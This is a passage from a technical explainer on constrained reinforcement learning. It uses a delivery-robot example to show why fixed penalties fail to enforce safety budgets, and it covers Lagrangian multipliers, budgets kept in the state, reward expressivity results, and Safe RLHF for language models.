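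With two routes the comparison is simple, but the number of admissible policies can grow exponentially with the number of states, and the smallest change may favour any of them. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no fast general method exists unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. Under the same conjecture, for an environment with n combinations of state and action, no fast method can guarantee a change within a factor of n^((1−p)/2) of the smallest, for any fixed p between 0 and 1. With 10,000 combinations and p close to 0, that factor is nearly 100.

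The hard part is finding the smallest change to the rewards. If the size of the change doesn't matter, the designer can heavily penalize every inadmissible action, as long as the agent always has an admissible alternative. The problem is also easy if actions do not affect which state comes next, because the designer can then treat each state separately. Banihashem and colleagues give an exact solution for that case. It raises the reward of the best admissible action in each state and lowers any competing reward above a certain level.

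## Why a fixed penalty cannot stand in for a safety budget

A large enough penalty can replace a ban. Because a ban allows no violations, making the penalty larger than necessary does not change the optimal policy. A budget that allows some harm is harder to replace, because the penalty must be large enough to keep the agent within the budget but small enough to let the agent use it. Often no fixed penalty meets both conditions.

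With a budget of 0.04 injuries per delivery, the delivery robot does best to enter the corridor with probability 0.4, which earns 7.6. Now suppose the designer drops the budget and subtracts P points for each injury. If the robot enters the corridor with probability p, its expected return becomes

6 + 4p − 0.1Pp = 6 + (4 − 0.1P)p.

This is a straight line in p, so its highest point is at one end unless the line is flat.

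| Rule | Optimal p | Expected injuries | Expected reward before penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty below 40 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Penalty of exactly 40 | Any value | 0 to 0.1 | 6 to 10 |
| Penalty above 40 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Budget of 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 7.6 |

With a penalty of 39.99, the robot causes two and a half times as many injuries as the budget allows. With a penalty of 40.01, it earns 1.6 points less per delivery than it could within the budget. At exactly 40, the policy p = 0.4 is optimal, but so is taking the corridor every time, because both earn the same penalised reward.

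The penalty of 40 also does not depend on the size of the budget. A budget of 0.01 requires p = 0.1 and a budget of 0.09 requires p = 0.9, yet 40 is the only penalty that makes either policy optimal. An engineer who knew only the penalty could not work out how many injuries the designer would accept.

### Policies that have to randomise

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward produces an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. In some constrained MDPs, every deterministic policy either exceeds the safety budget or earns less reward than the best feasible policy. In these cases, any penalty that makes the best feasible policy optimal also makes some deterministic policy optimal, even though that deterministic policy does not solve the constrained problem.

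*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example with two states, left and right. On the left, the agent can stay or move right. On the right, it can only stay. The agent must maximise the first of two rewards while keeping the second at least 0 on average. Staying on the left earns 0 of both rewards, and staying on the right earns 1 of both. Moving from left to right earns 1 of the first but −1 of the second. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts.

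Let β be the probability that an episode starts on the left, and q the probability that the agent stays there. The requirement on the second reward is

(1 − β) − β(1 − q) ≥ 0, or q ≥ (2β − 1)/β.

Moving earns more of the first reward, so the agent should stay as rarely as the requirement allows. The best q is 1/3 when β is 0.6 and 3/4 when β is 0.8. Each episode that starts on the right earns a point of the second reward, which offsets one move in another episode, so the agent must move less often when such episodes are rare.

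In an ordinary MDP, one policy is best from every starting state, however often each start occurs. Putting a fixed weight λ on the second reward still gives an ordinary MDP, so it can't reproduce this solution. A move is worth 1 − λ, whatever β is. The best multiplier for every β between 0.5 and 1 is λ = 1, where moving and staying are tied, so λ doesn't determine the correct q, which ranges from 0 to 1. Similarly, if a delivery company had a budget for average injuries over all its jobs, the risk it could accept on one job would depend on how many harmless jobs it had.

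### The scalarisation fallacy

The standard way to solve a constrained MDP puts the reward and the budget into one expression, the Lagrangian. For the delivery robot, it is

L(p, λ) = 6 + 4p − λ(0.1p − 0.04).

We can treat this as a game in which the robot picks p to maximize L and an opponent picks a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to minimize it. If the robot goes over budget, the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. If the robot stays under budget, the opponent does best with λ = 0. The game's solution is p = 0.4 and λ = 40.

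Szepesvári explains why it doesn't work to calculate the 40 first and then train the robot on its reward minus 40 points per injury. With λ = 40, L is 7.6 for every value of p, so the right policy is only one of infinitely many that maximise L. He compares this to Rock-Paper-Scissors. Any strategy breaks even against an opponent who chooses all three at random with equal probability, but a player who always picked rock would start losing as soon as the opponent noticed. The robot likewise needs a policy that would still be good if the opponent changed λ. Only p = 0.4 qualifies, because the robot is then exactly on budget and L does not depend on λ.

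*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) calls this mistake the scalarisation fallacy, because it merges the reward and the cost into a single number, or scalar. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same name and stresses that even the optimal multiplier does not help if it is fixed.

A designer who knows a small environment completely can avoid the multiplier by solving a linear program whose unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state. Let x be the share of deliveries through the corridor and y the share through the detour. The program maximises 10x + 6y subject to x + y = 1 and 0.1x ≤ 0.04, which gives x = 0.4. In most reinforcement learning problems, nobody can write down the whole program, so researchers return to the multiplier and let it vary.

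### Adjusting the penalty during training

Lagrangian training repeats two updates:

1. Improve the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost, using any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. Measure the policy's expected cost J_c, and replace λ with λ + η(J_c − d), or with 0 if the result is negative.

Here d is the budget and η is the step size. The penalty weight rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. The designer supplies the budget, and the algorithm searches for the weight.

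Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove that an algorithm of this kind, RCPO, converges with probability 1 to a policy that meets the constraint. RCPO updates the estimated values fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest. The theorem does not guarantee that the resulting policy is the best feasible one. Its main assumption is that every local minimum of the expected cost is within budget, so an agent that only reduces its cost will eventually become feasible. A robot with a limit on average torque satisfies this assumption if it can always learn to use no torque.

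In the delivery robot example, λ can cycle instead of converging. Suppose λ starts at 1, η is 100, and the robot finds the best policy for the current λ before each update. Each round in the corridor is over budget by 0.06 and adds 6 to λ, which reaches 43 after seven rounds. The robot then switches to the detour, which is under budget by 0.04, so λ falls by 4 to 39 and the robot returns to the corridor. From then on, λ repeats the sequence 43, 39, 45, 41, 37, and the robot takes the detour, corridor, detour, detour and corridor, respectively.

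Over each cycle, the robot uses the corridor in two rounds out of five. Its average injury rate is 0.04 and its average reward is 7.6, exactly as under the best feasible policy, but it never adopts that policy. If training ends on a corridor round, the designer gets a robot that injures someone in one delivery out of ten.

Convergence results like RCPO's usually require the policy that training settles on to change smoothly with λ, but the delivery robot's policy jumps from one extreme to the other as λ passes 40. Szepesvári criticises changing λ slowly for this reason, and says that nearly all papers with two learning speeds do it. In his simulation, an agent has to take a costly action at least half the time. When λ changed slowly, the agent kept swinging between always and never taking the action. When the policy changed slowly and λ quickly, the agent settled at taking it half the time,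 though with slow and "rather worrysome" oscillations along the way.

### Making the last policy safe

A designer could save every policy from training and pick one at random for each delivery. The delivery robot would meet its budget if the saved policies covered whole cycles. With large neural networks, this requires storing many copies, and Moskovitz and colleagues point out that averaging the networks' parameters into a single copy doesn't work.

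Averaging over several runs can also hide the problem. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. The averaged learning curve looked stable, but in a single run the walker alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground.

Their remedy is "optimistic" gradients. Each update uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, to account for where the other side of the game is heading. For example, suppose one player chooses x to make the product xy small and the other chooses y to make it large. Ordinary gradient steps spiral away from the solution, where x and y are both 0, but optimistic steps reach it. The updates to λ and the policy must both be optimistic, because if only one is, the two may keep circling.

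Ding and colleagues prove that the last policy converges under two methods, provided that some policy meets the constraint by some margin. One method uses optimistic gradients, and the other adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a small extra term for λ. The bonus helps by making the policy change gradually as λ changes. With a temperature of 1, the delivery robot's probability of taking the corridor falls smoothly as λ rises, reaching 0.4 when λ is about 44. λ can then settle there instead of jumping back and forth across 40. The added terms shift the solution slightly, but making them smaller reduces the shift. Ding and colleagues add that training against a slightly stricter limit can eliminate violations by the last policy.

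While the entropy bonus applies, a fixed penalty of 44 would also keep the delivery robot within its budget, but the designer would have to know the rewards and the risk to find that number. If the corridor's reward rose from 10 to 11, the robot would enter the corridor in about 64% of deliveries and exceed the budget again. A multiplier that was still adjusting would rise to about 54 and bring that share back to 40%.

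### Fixed weights in experiments

Besides the problem with randomisation, researchers struggle in practice to find a fixed weight that gives acceptable behaviour at all.

Tessler and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots whose average torque had to stay below 25% in order to spare their motors. They trained each robot with four fixed weights on torque and with RCPO. None of the four weights kept all six robots within the limit. The results for two of the robots show how differently the same weight can act:

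| Weight on torque | Half-cheetah: torque | Half-cheetah: reward | Walker: torque | Walker: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 2,990 | 24.6% | 3,364 |
| 0.00001 | 40.8% | 2,462 | 28.4% | 3,199 |
| 0.1 | 13.9% | −0.4 | 13.6% | 824 |
| 100 | 13.9% | −2.4 | 17.8% | 266 |
| Adjusted by RCPO | 26.7% | 1,547 | 25.2% | 592 |

For the half-cheetah, the fixed weights gave either far too much torque or no useful movement, while RCPO came close to the limit with a good reward. The walker met the limit without any penalty and earned more than five times as much reward that way as with RCPO. RCPO also finished slightly over the 25% limit in three of the six tasks. The comparison put fixed weights at a disadvantage, because 0.00001 and 0.1 differ by a factor of 10,000 and a better value may lie between them.

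Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) searched more finely in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, a prototype for video-game characters, had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They chose seven possible weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and tried every combination.

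- With the marker requirement alone, all 7 agents met it, and many also did well at the task.
- With the marker and the lava, 2 of 49 agents met both requirements and did well.
- With all three requirements, none of the 343 agents did.

The alternative was to turn each requirement into a cost that is 1 when the agent breaks it and 0 otherwise. The limit on the average cost is then the permitted rate of violations, which a designer can choose without trial runs. Lagrangian training met each limit when it was the only one. With five limits at once, the agent obeyed them all but never learned to reach the goal. It succeeded after Roy and colleagues added a sixth constraint, reaching the goal in 99% of episodes, and let that constraint's multiplier strengthen the main reward. These agents trained for 10 million steps and those in the weight search for 3 million, so the comparison somewhat favours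 the constraints.

The multiplier can cause its own problems when the agent cannot meet a limit. Roy and colleagues required an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and replaced this limit with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. By then the multiplier had grown so large that learning collapsed. Training stayed stable when they rescaled the reward and cost weights to sum to 1.

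A penalty's weight may not have the effect its size suggests. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) studied GRPO, an algorithm widely used to fine-tune language models. GRPO makes several attempts at the same task and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The researchers trained agents to cross a ten-by-ten grid, a fifth of it lava, with fixed lava penalties between 0 and 1. When they combined the reward and the penalty before this rescaling, a penalty of 0.01 was enough to bring lava visits near the minimum, and larger penalties could reduce them little further.

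The division by the standard deviation explains this. When no attempt in a group reaches the goal, the attempts differ only in how much lava they touched, and dividing by the standard deviation scales those differences to the same size whether the penalty is 0.01 or 1. When Girgis and colleagues rescaled the reward and the penalty separately and then combined them, lava visits fell gradually as the penalty rose, and more agents reached the goal. The same change made multipliers work better. With a limit of 1% on lava visits, the agents made use of the visits they were allowed instead of avoiding lava regardless of the effect on their reward.

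They also fine-tuned a vision-language model to plan routes for a car. The target was to satisfy each of three rules in 99% of scenes: cause no collisions, stay within the drivable area and travel in the correct direction. The table gives the results on difficult test scenes recorded from real driving. The overall score also counts progress and comfort.

| Training | No collision caused | On drivable area | Right direction | Overall score |
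|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.651 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 90.0% | 0.490 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 97.1% | 0.623 |
| GRPO with multipliers | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.774 |
| PPO with multipliers | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.737 |

Both sets of fixed weights made the model drive worse than before, and both versions with multipliers improved it. But only one of the six rates with multipliers reached 99%. In simulated scenes that started with the car slightly off course, none reached 99%, and compliance with the drivable-area rule fell to 83% for GRPO and 81% for PPO. A multiplier responds to violations in the training scenes, so it can't correct for those that appear only after training.

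### Budgets for language models

Developers of language models face a similar conflict, because a model that refuses every request is harmless but useless. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied constrained reinforcement learning to this problem. They asked people to compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and to label each answer as safe or unsafe. They used these judgements to train two models, one that assigns each answer a reward for helpfulness and one that assigns a cost for harm. The cost is meant to be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. Training then maximises the reward minus the cost times a multiplier.

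They started from a limit on every answer: no answer should have a cost above 0. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, they replaced it with a limit on the average,

E[C] + d ≤ 0,

where C is the cost of an answer and d is a margin that the designer sets. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) likewise describes the limit on the average as a relaxation of a limit on the outputs.

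The relaxation weakens the constraint more here than it does for the delivery robot. When a cost counts violations, a limit on its average also limits the probability of a violation. The cost here can be negative, though, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Suppose nine in ten of a model's answers are harmless, with a cost of −2 each, and the rest are harmful, with a cost of 10 each. The average cost is −0.8, which meets a limit of 0 even though one answer in ten is harmful. A larger d makes the limit stricter but doesn't turn it into a limit on the share of harmful answers.

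Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and human evaluators then found it both more helpful and less harmful. They also report a better balance between the two aims than fixed weights gave. They call the fixed-weight method "reward shaping" and cite the 1999 paper of Ng, Harada and Russell, but a fixed weight on a cost is a penalty and does not have the potential-based form that the paper's theorem covers. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes an earlier use of the method on the same model, in which costs fell and rewards rose across the test prompts, as scored by the learned models. Such results show an improvement but do not measure how often the model still gives a harmful answer.

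Later work has changed what the budget guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and adds a statistical one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists further variants, including one that constrains the whole distribution of costs rather than only their average. Its own method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates an answer.

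*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps the multiplier. The cap prevents the runaway growth that Roy and colleagues saw, but the agent stays within the safety budget only if the cap is high enough. With a cap of 30, the delivery robot would take the corridor every time.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed weight, in a form that escapes the scalarisation fallacy. The weight applies only to the amount by which the average cost of a batch of answers exceeds the limit. For the delivery robot, the objective would be

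6 + 4p − w × max(0, 0.1p − 0.04).

The robot incurs no penalty up to p = 0.4. If w is above 40, each further increase in p loses more than it gains, so the best policy is p = 0.4 and the designer doesn't have to find an exact value of w. Unlike a penalty of w points per injury, this penalty can't be calculated from a single delivery, because it depends on whether the policy's average over many deliveries is above 0.04. An ordinary MDP therefore can't include it as a reward, and the training algorithm has to estimate the average separately.

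### The case for a fixed weight

A fixed penalty can still be a reasonable choice. Moskovitz and colleagues note that it nearly suffices when the budget is close to the lowest or highest cost any policy can have. A budget of zero is at the low end. At the high end, a budget of 0.1 injuries allows the delivery robot to use the corridor every time, so a penalty of 0 gives the right policy.

The loss in between also depends on how many good options the agent has. Suppose the delivery robot has a third route that earns 8 points and injures someone in 3% of deliveries. Any penalty between about 29 and 67 makes this route the best. The route keeps the robot within the budget of 0.04 and earns 0.29 points less than the best feasible policy, which mixes this route with occasional trips through the corridor. In a large task with many such intermediate policies, a well-chosen penalty may lose very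 little reward.

Some designers would not want the mixed policy anyway. Szepesvári observes that randomisation is hard to justify in applications such as autonomous driving, because it raises questions of accountability. Someone injured in the corridor might reasonably ask why the robot had not taken the detour, and it would be a poor answer to say that the route was picked at random. If the robot has to take the same route every time, the detour is its best choice within a budget of 0.04, and any penalty above 40 will make it take the detour.

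Even so, a penalty doesn't always find the best deterministic policy. If the third route earns 7 and has an injury rate of exactly 0.04, it becomes the best single route within the budget. But it beats the detour only if the penalty is below 25, and it beats the corridor only if the penalty is above 50, so no penalty makes it the top choice. Searching directly for a deterministic policy is also hard, since Szepesvári shows that even checking whether any such policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard in general.

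The best reason to prefer a fixed penalty is that it makes explicit how much reward would justify a violation. A budget makes the same trade but leaves that amount implicit. If a delivery through the corridor earned 6.01 points instead of 10, a robot with a budget of 0.04 would still use the corridor for 40% of deliveries, injuring four people in every hundred deliveries for a total gain of 0.4 points. A penalty of just 5 points per injury would prevent this. But if the corridor earned 100 points, that penalty would have no effect, while the budget would still limit the robot to four injuries per hundred deliveries. A designer who worries about both cases can use the penalty and the budget together.

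## Keeping the budget in the state, and what rewards can express

So far, the delivery robot has chosen its route without knowing how often it has already used the corridor. If the state includes the remaining budget, the reward can depend on it. An ordinary reward can then enforce some budgets that no fixed penalty could enforce before.

### Ten deliveries and a counter

Suppose an episode now consists of ten deliveries, and the designer allows at most four corridor trips. The state includes a counter that starts at 4 and drops by 1 with each corridor trip. The robot loses P points for every trip it makes after the counter has reached 0. If it makes k corridor trips in total, it earns on average

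60 + 4k − P × max(0, k − 4).

Each of the first four corridor trips adds 4 points, and each later one adds 4 − P. If P is above 4, the best policy makes exactly four corridor trips and earns 76 points in total. This is 7.6 points per delivery, the same as the best randomised policy earns under a budget of 0.04 injuries. The robot doesn't need to randomise, because it can take the corridor until the counter shows 0 and then take the detour. The penalty doesn't need fine tuning either, since any P above 4 has the same effect.

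The counter limits exposure in every run, but it limits injuries only on average. Four corridor trips cause 0.4 injuries on average, with a 34% chance of at least one. In one run out of 10,000, all four trips injure someone.

Counting injuries would not enforce the same budget. As with a single delivery, any per-run limit below 1 bans the corridor. A limit of 1 lets the robot use the corridor until it hurts someone, which averages 6.5 trips and 0.65 injuries per run. To get an average of 0.4 injuries, the designer has to count trips and already know that each one carries a 10% risk of injury.

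A counter can also leave part of a budget unused. A budget of 0.045 injuries per delivery allows four and a half trips in ten deliveries, so a deterministic robot has to stop at four. Over 20 deliveries, it could make nine trips and use the whole budget.

### The remaining budget as a state variable

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turn this idea into a general method. ("Sauté" is short for "safety augmented".) They limit the discounted total cost of each run, and assume that costs are never negative. The method changes the environment in three ways:

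1. The state includes the remaining budget z, which starts at the full budget d.
2. After each step, the program subtracts that step's cost from z and divides the result by the discount factor for costs.
3. Whenever z is below 0, a large penalty n replaces the task's ordinary reward.

Step 2 must divide by the discount factor because later costs count for less, so the same budget covers more of them. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that starts with a budget of 1 and incurs a cost of 0.1 has 0.9 left, which is enough for a cost of 1 on the next step.

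Since costs can't be negative, a run that has gone over budget stays over budget. If the penalty n were infinite, a policy with any chance of exceeding the budget would have an infinitely bad expected return, so the budget would hold with probability 1. Sootla and colleagues prove that in deterministic environments, the constrained problem and this augmented problem have the same optimal policies. They also prove that in random environments, each finite n gives an ordinary MDP, where the best action depends on the state and the remaining budget. As n grows, the optimal values approach those of the problem with an infinite penalty. A program has to use a finite n, so in general it solves the infinite version only approximately.

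In effect, the method turns a budget for every run into a ban on states with a negative z. If z can take only finitely many values, the earlier result on bans in finite environments applies under the same conditions, so a large enough finite penalty is sufficient.

Sootla and colleagues implement the method as a wrapper around the environment, so existing learning algorithms work with it without modification. The budget d is only the starting value of z, so a policy trained with one budget can work with others. Training with randomly chosen starting budgets can produce one policy for a range of budgets.

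Keeping the budget in the state makes the state larger. In a table, the delivery counter needs at least five copies of each original state, and three separate budgets with 100 levels each would need a million copies. A neural network needs only one extra input per budget, but it still needs experience at different budget levels to learn how to act there.

### Multipliers that keep moving

For a system that runs indefinitely, a designer may want to limit the long-run average cost instead. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) does this by adding the multiplier λ to the state. During training, the program samples many values of λ and learns one policy that specifies how to act for each. In use, the policy is fixed, but λ still changes. It starts at 0, and the program updates it after each short period of acting, as in Lagrangian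 training.

When the delivery robot's multiplier cycled during training, the designer risked ending up with a policy that always took the corridor. Here the cycling lets the robot meet its budget, because λ records past overruns.

The guarantee assumes that some policy meets every limit with room to spare, that the signals are bounded, and that each period gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run averages. Under these assumptions, a run meets every limit in the long run with probability 1, and its expected average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size and B is the largest possible gap between a signal and its limit. The theorem doesn't establish that the policy in use at any given moment is close to optimal, so the guarantee no longer applies if the designer freezes λ.

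A limit that holds only in the long run can allow a lot of harm first. Suppose the delivery robot updates λ after every delivery with η = 1. An injury raises λ by 0.96 and a harmless delivery lowers it by 0.04. The robot uses the corridor until λ passes 40, which takes about 660 deliveries on average. By then it has injured about 66 people, 40 more than the budget allows. With η = 10, the excess is only about 4 people, but the bound on lost reward rises from about 0.5 to 4.6 points per delivery, more than the 1.6 points lost by always taking the detour. Starting λ near 40 would avoid the problem, but the designer would have to know the risk and the rewards to choose that number.

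Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested the method on an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. After a million training iterations, they ran the agent 100 times for 200,000 steps each, and every run met all four requirements. The agent had no other reward to maximise, so the test doesn't show how much reward the method gives up to meet the requirements.

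### Charging only the runs that go over

An ordinary penalty applies to every unit of cost, including those the budget allows. If the state includes the accumulated cost, a program can penalize only the runs that exceed the budget. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues apply no penalty until a run exceeds its budget. They then subtract λ times the run's entire cost so far from the reward, and after that λ times each further cost.

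One of their examples has a budget of 4 and three routes. Two earn 8 with a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 with a cost of 3. An ordinary penalty of λ per unit of cost makes the third route best only when λ is above 2.5, because the penalty also applies to that route. If the penalty applies only to runs over budget, any λ above 1 is enough.

Jiang and colleagues want the same approach to cover several kinds of limit. As λ goes to infinity, it enforces the budget in every run. For a limit on expected cost, they give a formula for a λ above which every optimal policy is feasible, but a feasible policy can be far from the best one. If the ten-delivery robot has an expected budget of 0.4 injuries, any run with an injury exceeds 0.4, so this method penalizes every injury by λ. The formula gives λ = 100, and the robot always takes the detour, earning 60 points when it could earn 76 within the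 same expected budget.

Another concern is tail risk, meaning the harm in the worst runs. If the program penalizes only the amount by which a run exceeds its limit, each λ corresponds to some cap β on the expected excess. The designer chooses λ but not β, and many values of β may be unattainable. In the delivery example, a penalty below 4 per extra corridor trip leads to six extra trips and a penalty above 4 leads to none, so no λ singles out a policy that averages one extra trip.

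Jiang and colleagues combined these penalties with standard learning algorithms, with five runs each. On a grid with a cost limit of 2, the two new methods, Safe DQN and Safe SAC, met the limit after 1,000 episodes. A competing method earned the most reward of the constrained methods, but its average cost was more than double the limit. On two simulated driving tasks with a limit of 15, Safe SAC earned the highest reward among the methods that met the limit. The penalty alone may not explain this result, because Safe SAC also rejects actions whose estimated total cost would exceed the budget. But the penalty did matter in the grid task, where weights of 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, while a weight of 0.001 performed much like no penalty.

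### Two meanings of "express"

These constructions show that adding memory lets a reward enforce more kinds of budget. Whether a reward can express a given requirement depends on the definition of "express", and papers that seem to disagree often use different ones.

Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe a weak and a strong definition of what it means for a reward to express a task. Under the weak one, the reward must make the desired policy optimal. For any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, such a reward exists, because the designer can give 1 point for the action the policy would choose and 0 for every other action.

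Under the strong definition, the reward must rank all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate prefer this definition because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward must also guide the choice between imperfect ones. They prove that a reward can reproduce a ranking based on several objectives only if the ranking orders policies by a fixed weighted sum of those objectives. A constrained ranking puts feasible policies first, in order of reward, and then infeasible ones, in order of cost. It meets this condition only in trivial cases, such as when every policy is feasible.

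For a single delivery with a budget of 0.04, the correct ranking starts at p = 0.4 and goes down to p = 0, followed by the infeasible policies from just above 0.4 up to 1. Under any reward, the expected return is linear in p, so a reward can only rank the policies in increasing order of p, in decreasing order of p, or as all equal.

The counter gives the right optimal policy for ten deliveries, but it doesn't rank all policies correctly either. Suppose P is 100. A robot that always takes the detour never breaks the limit and earns 60. A robot that takes four corridor trips, plus a fifth in 1% of runs, sometimes breaks the limit but ranks higher because it earns an average of 75.04 after penalties. A larger P can correct this comparison, but the ranking will be wrong again if the probability of a fifth trip is small enough. If training produced only these two policies, choosing by reward would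 select the one that sometimes breaks the limit.

### What memory can and cannot repair

The reward hypothesis holds that maximising a sum of rewards can capture every goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories. A reward expresses the goal if it ranks policies the same way the preference does. The paper proves that such a reward exists, together with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, exactly when the preference satisfies five axioms.

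Four of these come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility. Completeness requires a verdict on every pair of distributions, and transitivity rules out cycles. Independence requires that mixing both options with the same third option not change which is better. Continuity requires that, if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C be exactly as good as B. These four are enough if the reward can depend on the entire history. Each step then earns the increase in utility:

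u(history after the step) − u(history before it).

The fifth axiom lets the reward depend on the latest step alone. It says that adding the same step to the start of two histories can shrink the difference in their value but cannot reverse it. A limit of four corridor trips breaks this rule if the robot has no counter. Four trips are better than three trips and a detour, but if both histories start with one more corridor trip, the first exceeds the limit and becomes worse. With the counter in the state, a reward based on the latest step can express the limit.

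Risk aversion also requires memory. An agent that values a total at its square root prefers a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 points or nothing, but if it already has 100 points, it prefers the gamble. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no reward on the original states can transform returns in this way for every conceivable sequence of states and actions. If the state includes the running total and there is no discounting, the designer can reward each step with the increase in the total's square root.

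A budget for expected cost violates the independence axiom, and adding memory doesn't fix this. With a budget of 0.04, the detour is better than the corridor because the corridor alone exceeds the budget. But if each option is taken with 40% probability and the detour with the remaining 60%, the corridor mixture is within budget and earns 7.6, while the detour mixture is still the detour and earns 6, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that constrained MDPs don't always fit their account of goals. A designer who finds independence convincing could take this as a reason to doubt average budgets, but one who thinks the acceptable risk on one delivery depends on the safety of the others has reason to reject the axiom.

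A strict ban breaks continuity because it ranks a safe but low-reward policy above any mixture that includes even a tiny chance of a violation, so there is no break-even mixture. A finite penalty can therefore give the right optimum and still misrank other policies.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways to state an objective, checking all 289 ordered pairs. One way can express another if it can produce all the same rankings of policies in every finite environment. They consider only policies that depend on the current state. They show that no scoring of complete runs can express a goal that requires some outcome to have a probability of at least 0.5, with no preference for higher probabilities, because the average score keeps changing as the probability rises above the threshold.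 A limit on the probability of injury has the same form, so rewards could not express it even if the robot had a perfect memory.

Subramani and colleagues also show that even a reward machine, which adds a finite memory to the reward, cannot express some objectives. With discounting, a slight change in a policy can only slightly change its value. Yet a robot that enters the corridor with probability 0.001 on each delivery will almost certainly enter it eventually if it works forever, whereas a robot with probability 0 never will. A rule stated in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually", can separate the two completely. They argue that none of the 17 options is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current methods.

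*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows that reward is enough for these problems in general only if it may change during training. A convex MDP minimises a convex function of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and constrained MDPs are a special case. Here a reward expresses a goal if it has exactly the same set of optimal solutions. The paper proves that no fixed reward does this for some convex goals, because every reward has a deterministic optimum and some of these goals do not. Instead, one algorithm sets a new reward in each round, an ordinary learner responds, and the average of the resulting policies approaches the solution. With suitable algorithms, the error bound halves when the number of rounds quadruples. As in Lagrangian training, the last policy alone may be poor.

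### Could some reward always do it?

For a ban, or a budget that applies to every run, some reward makes the right policies optimal, provided that the environment is finite, at least one policy complies, and the state shows the remaining budget. For a limit on expected cost or on the probability of a violation, there may be no such reward, even for a single delivery, because the return is linear in p. Spreading the budget over ten deliveries avoids this problem only because it replaces the average limit with a stricter one on each run.

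Even when a suitable reward exists, the designer may have no way of finding it. For example, a designer who doesn't know the optimal policy can't write a reward for copying it. Skalse and Abate make this objection about instructions such as "always be able to return to the start state", which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. In each particular environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies as the instruction requires, but in general no single reward does so in all environments. To write the reward for a given environment, the designer would have to list the states from which return is possible, and reinforcement learning is supposed to work without that knowledge.

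The counter also relies on the designer knowing the corridor's risk. If the risk is really 0.2, four corridor trips in ten deliveries cause an average of 0.08 injuries per delivery, twice the budget. The robot would still earn its 76 points, so its reward would not show the mistake. A multiplier adjusted according to recorded injuries would eventually reduce the corridor trips to two in ten, but only after people had been hurt.

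## Restricting what the agent can do

Penalties, multipliers and budgets in the state all change what the robot learns, but they don't block its actions. A constrained MDP defines which policies are solutions, but a learning algorithm can still produce a policy that isn't one, as when the delivery robot's Lagrangian training ended on a corridor round. Enforcing a requirement takes a mechanism that stops the robot from carrying out the forbidden action.

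### A limit of zero that training exceeds

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) measured how far trained policies fall short of a stated constraint on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated environments for testing safe reinforcement learning. In five tasks, a small robot or a car had to drive in circles, push a box or reach a goal without entering forbidden areas. In the other two, a hopping robot and a swimming robot had to stay below a speed limit. The researchers compared their algorithm with ten others, all with a cost limit of 0, and trained each for 20 million steps in five separate runs.

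One of the ten was Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO. At each update, it considers only policies close to the current one and picks the most rewarding of those within budget. If none is within budget, it ignores the reward and cuts the cost as fast as it can. Wagner and colleagues show how this can keep an agent from reaching the best policy. Suppose the agent must pass through a second state to get any reward, and in that state one action is harmless and another may cause a violation. While the agent still sometimes picks the unsafe action, entering that state more often raises its cost. CPO therefore never makes entering more likely, even though the best policy enters every time and then picks the harmless action.

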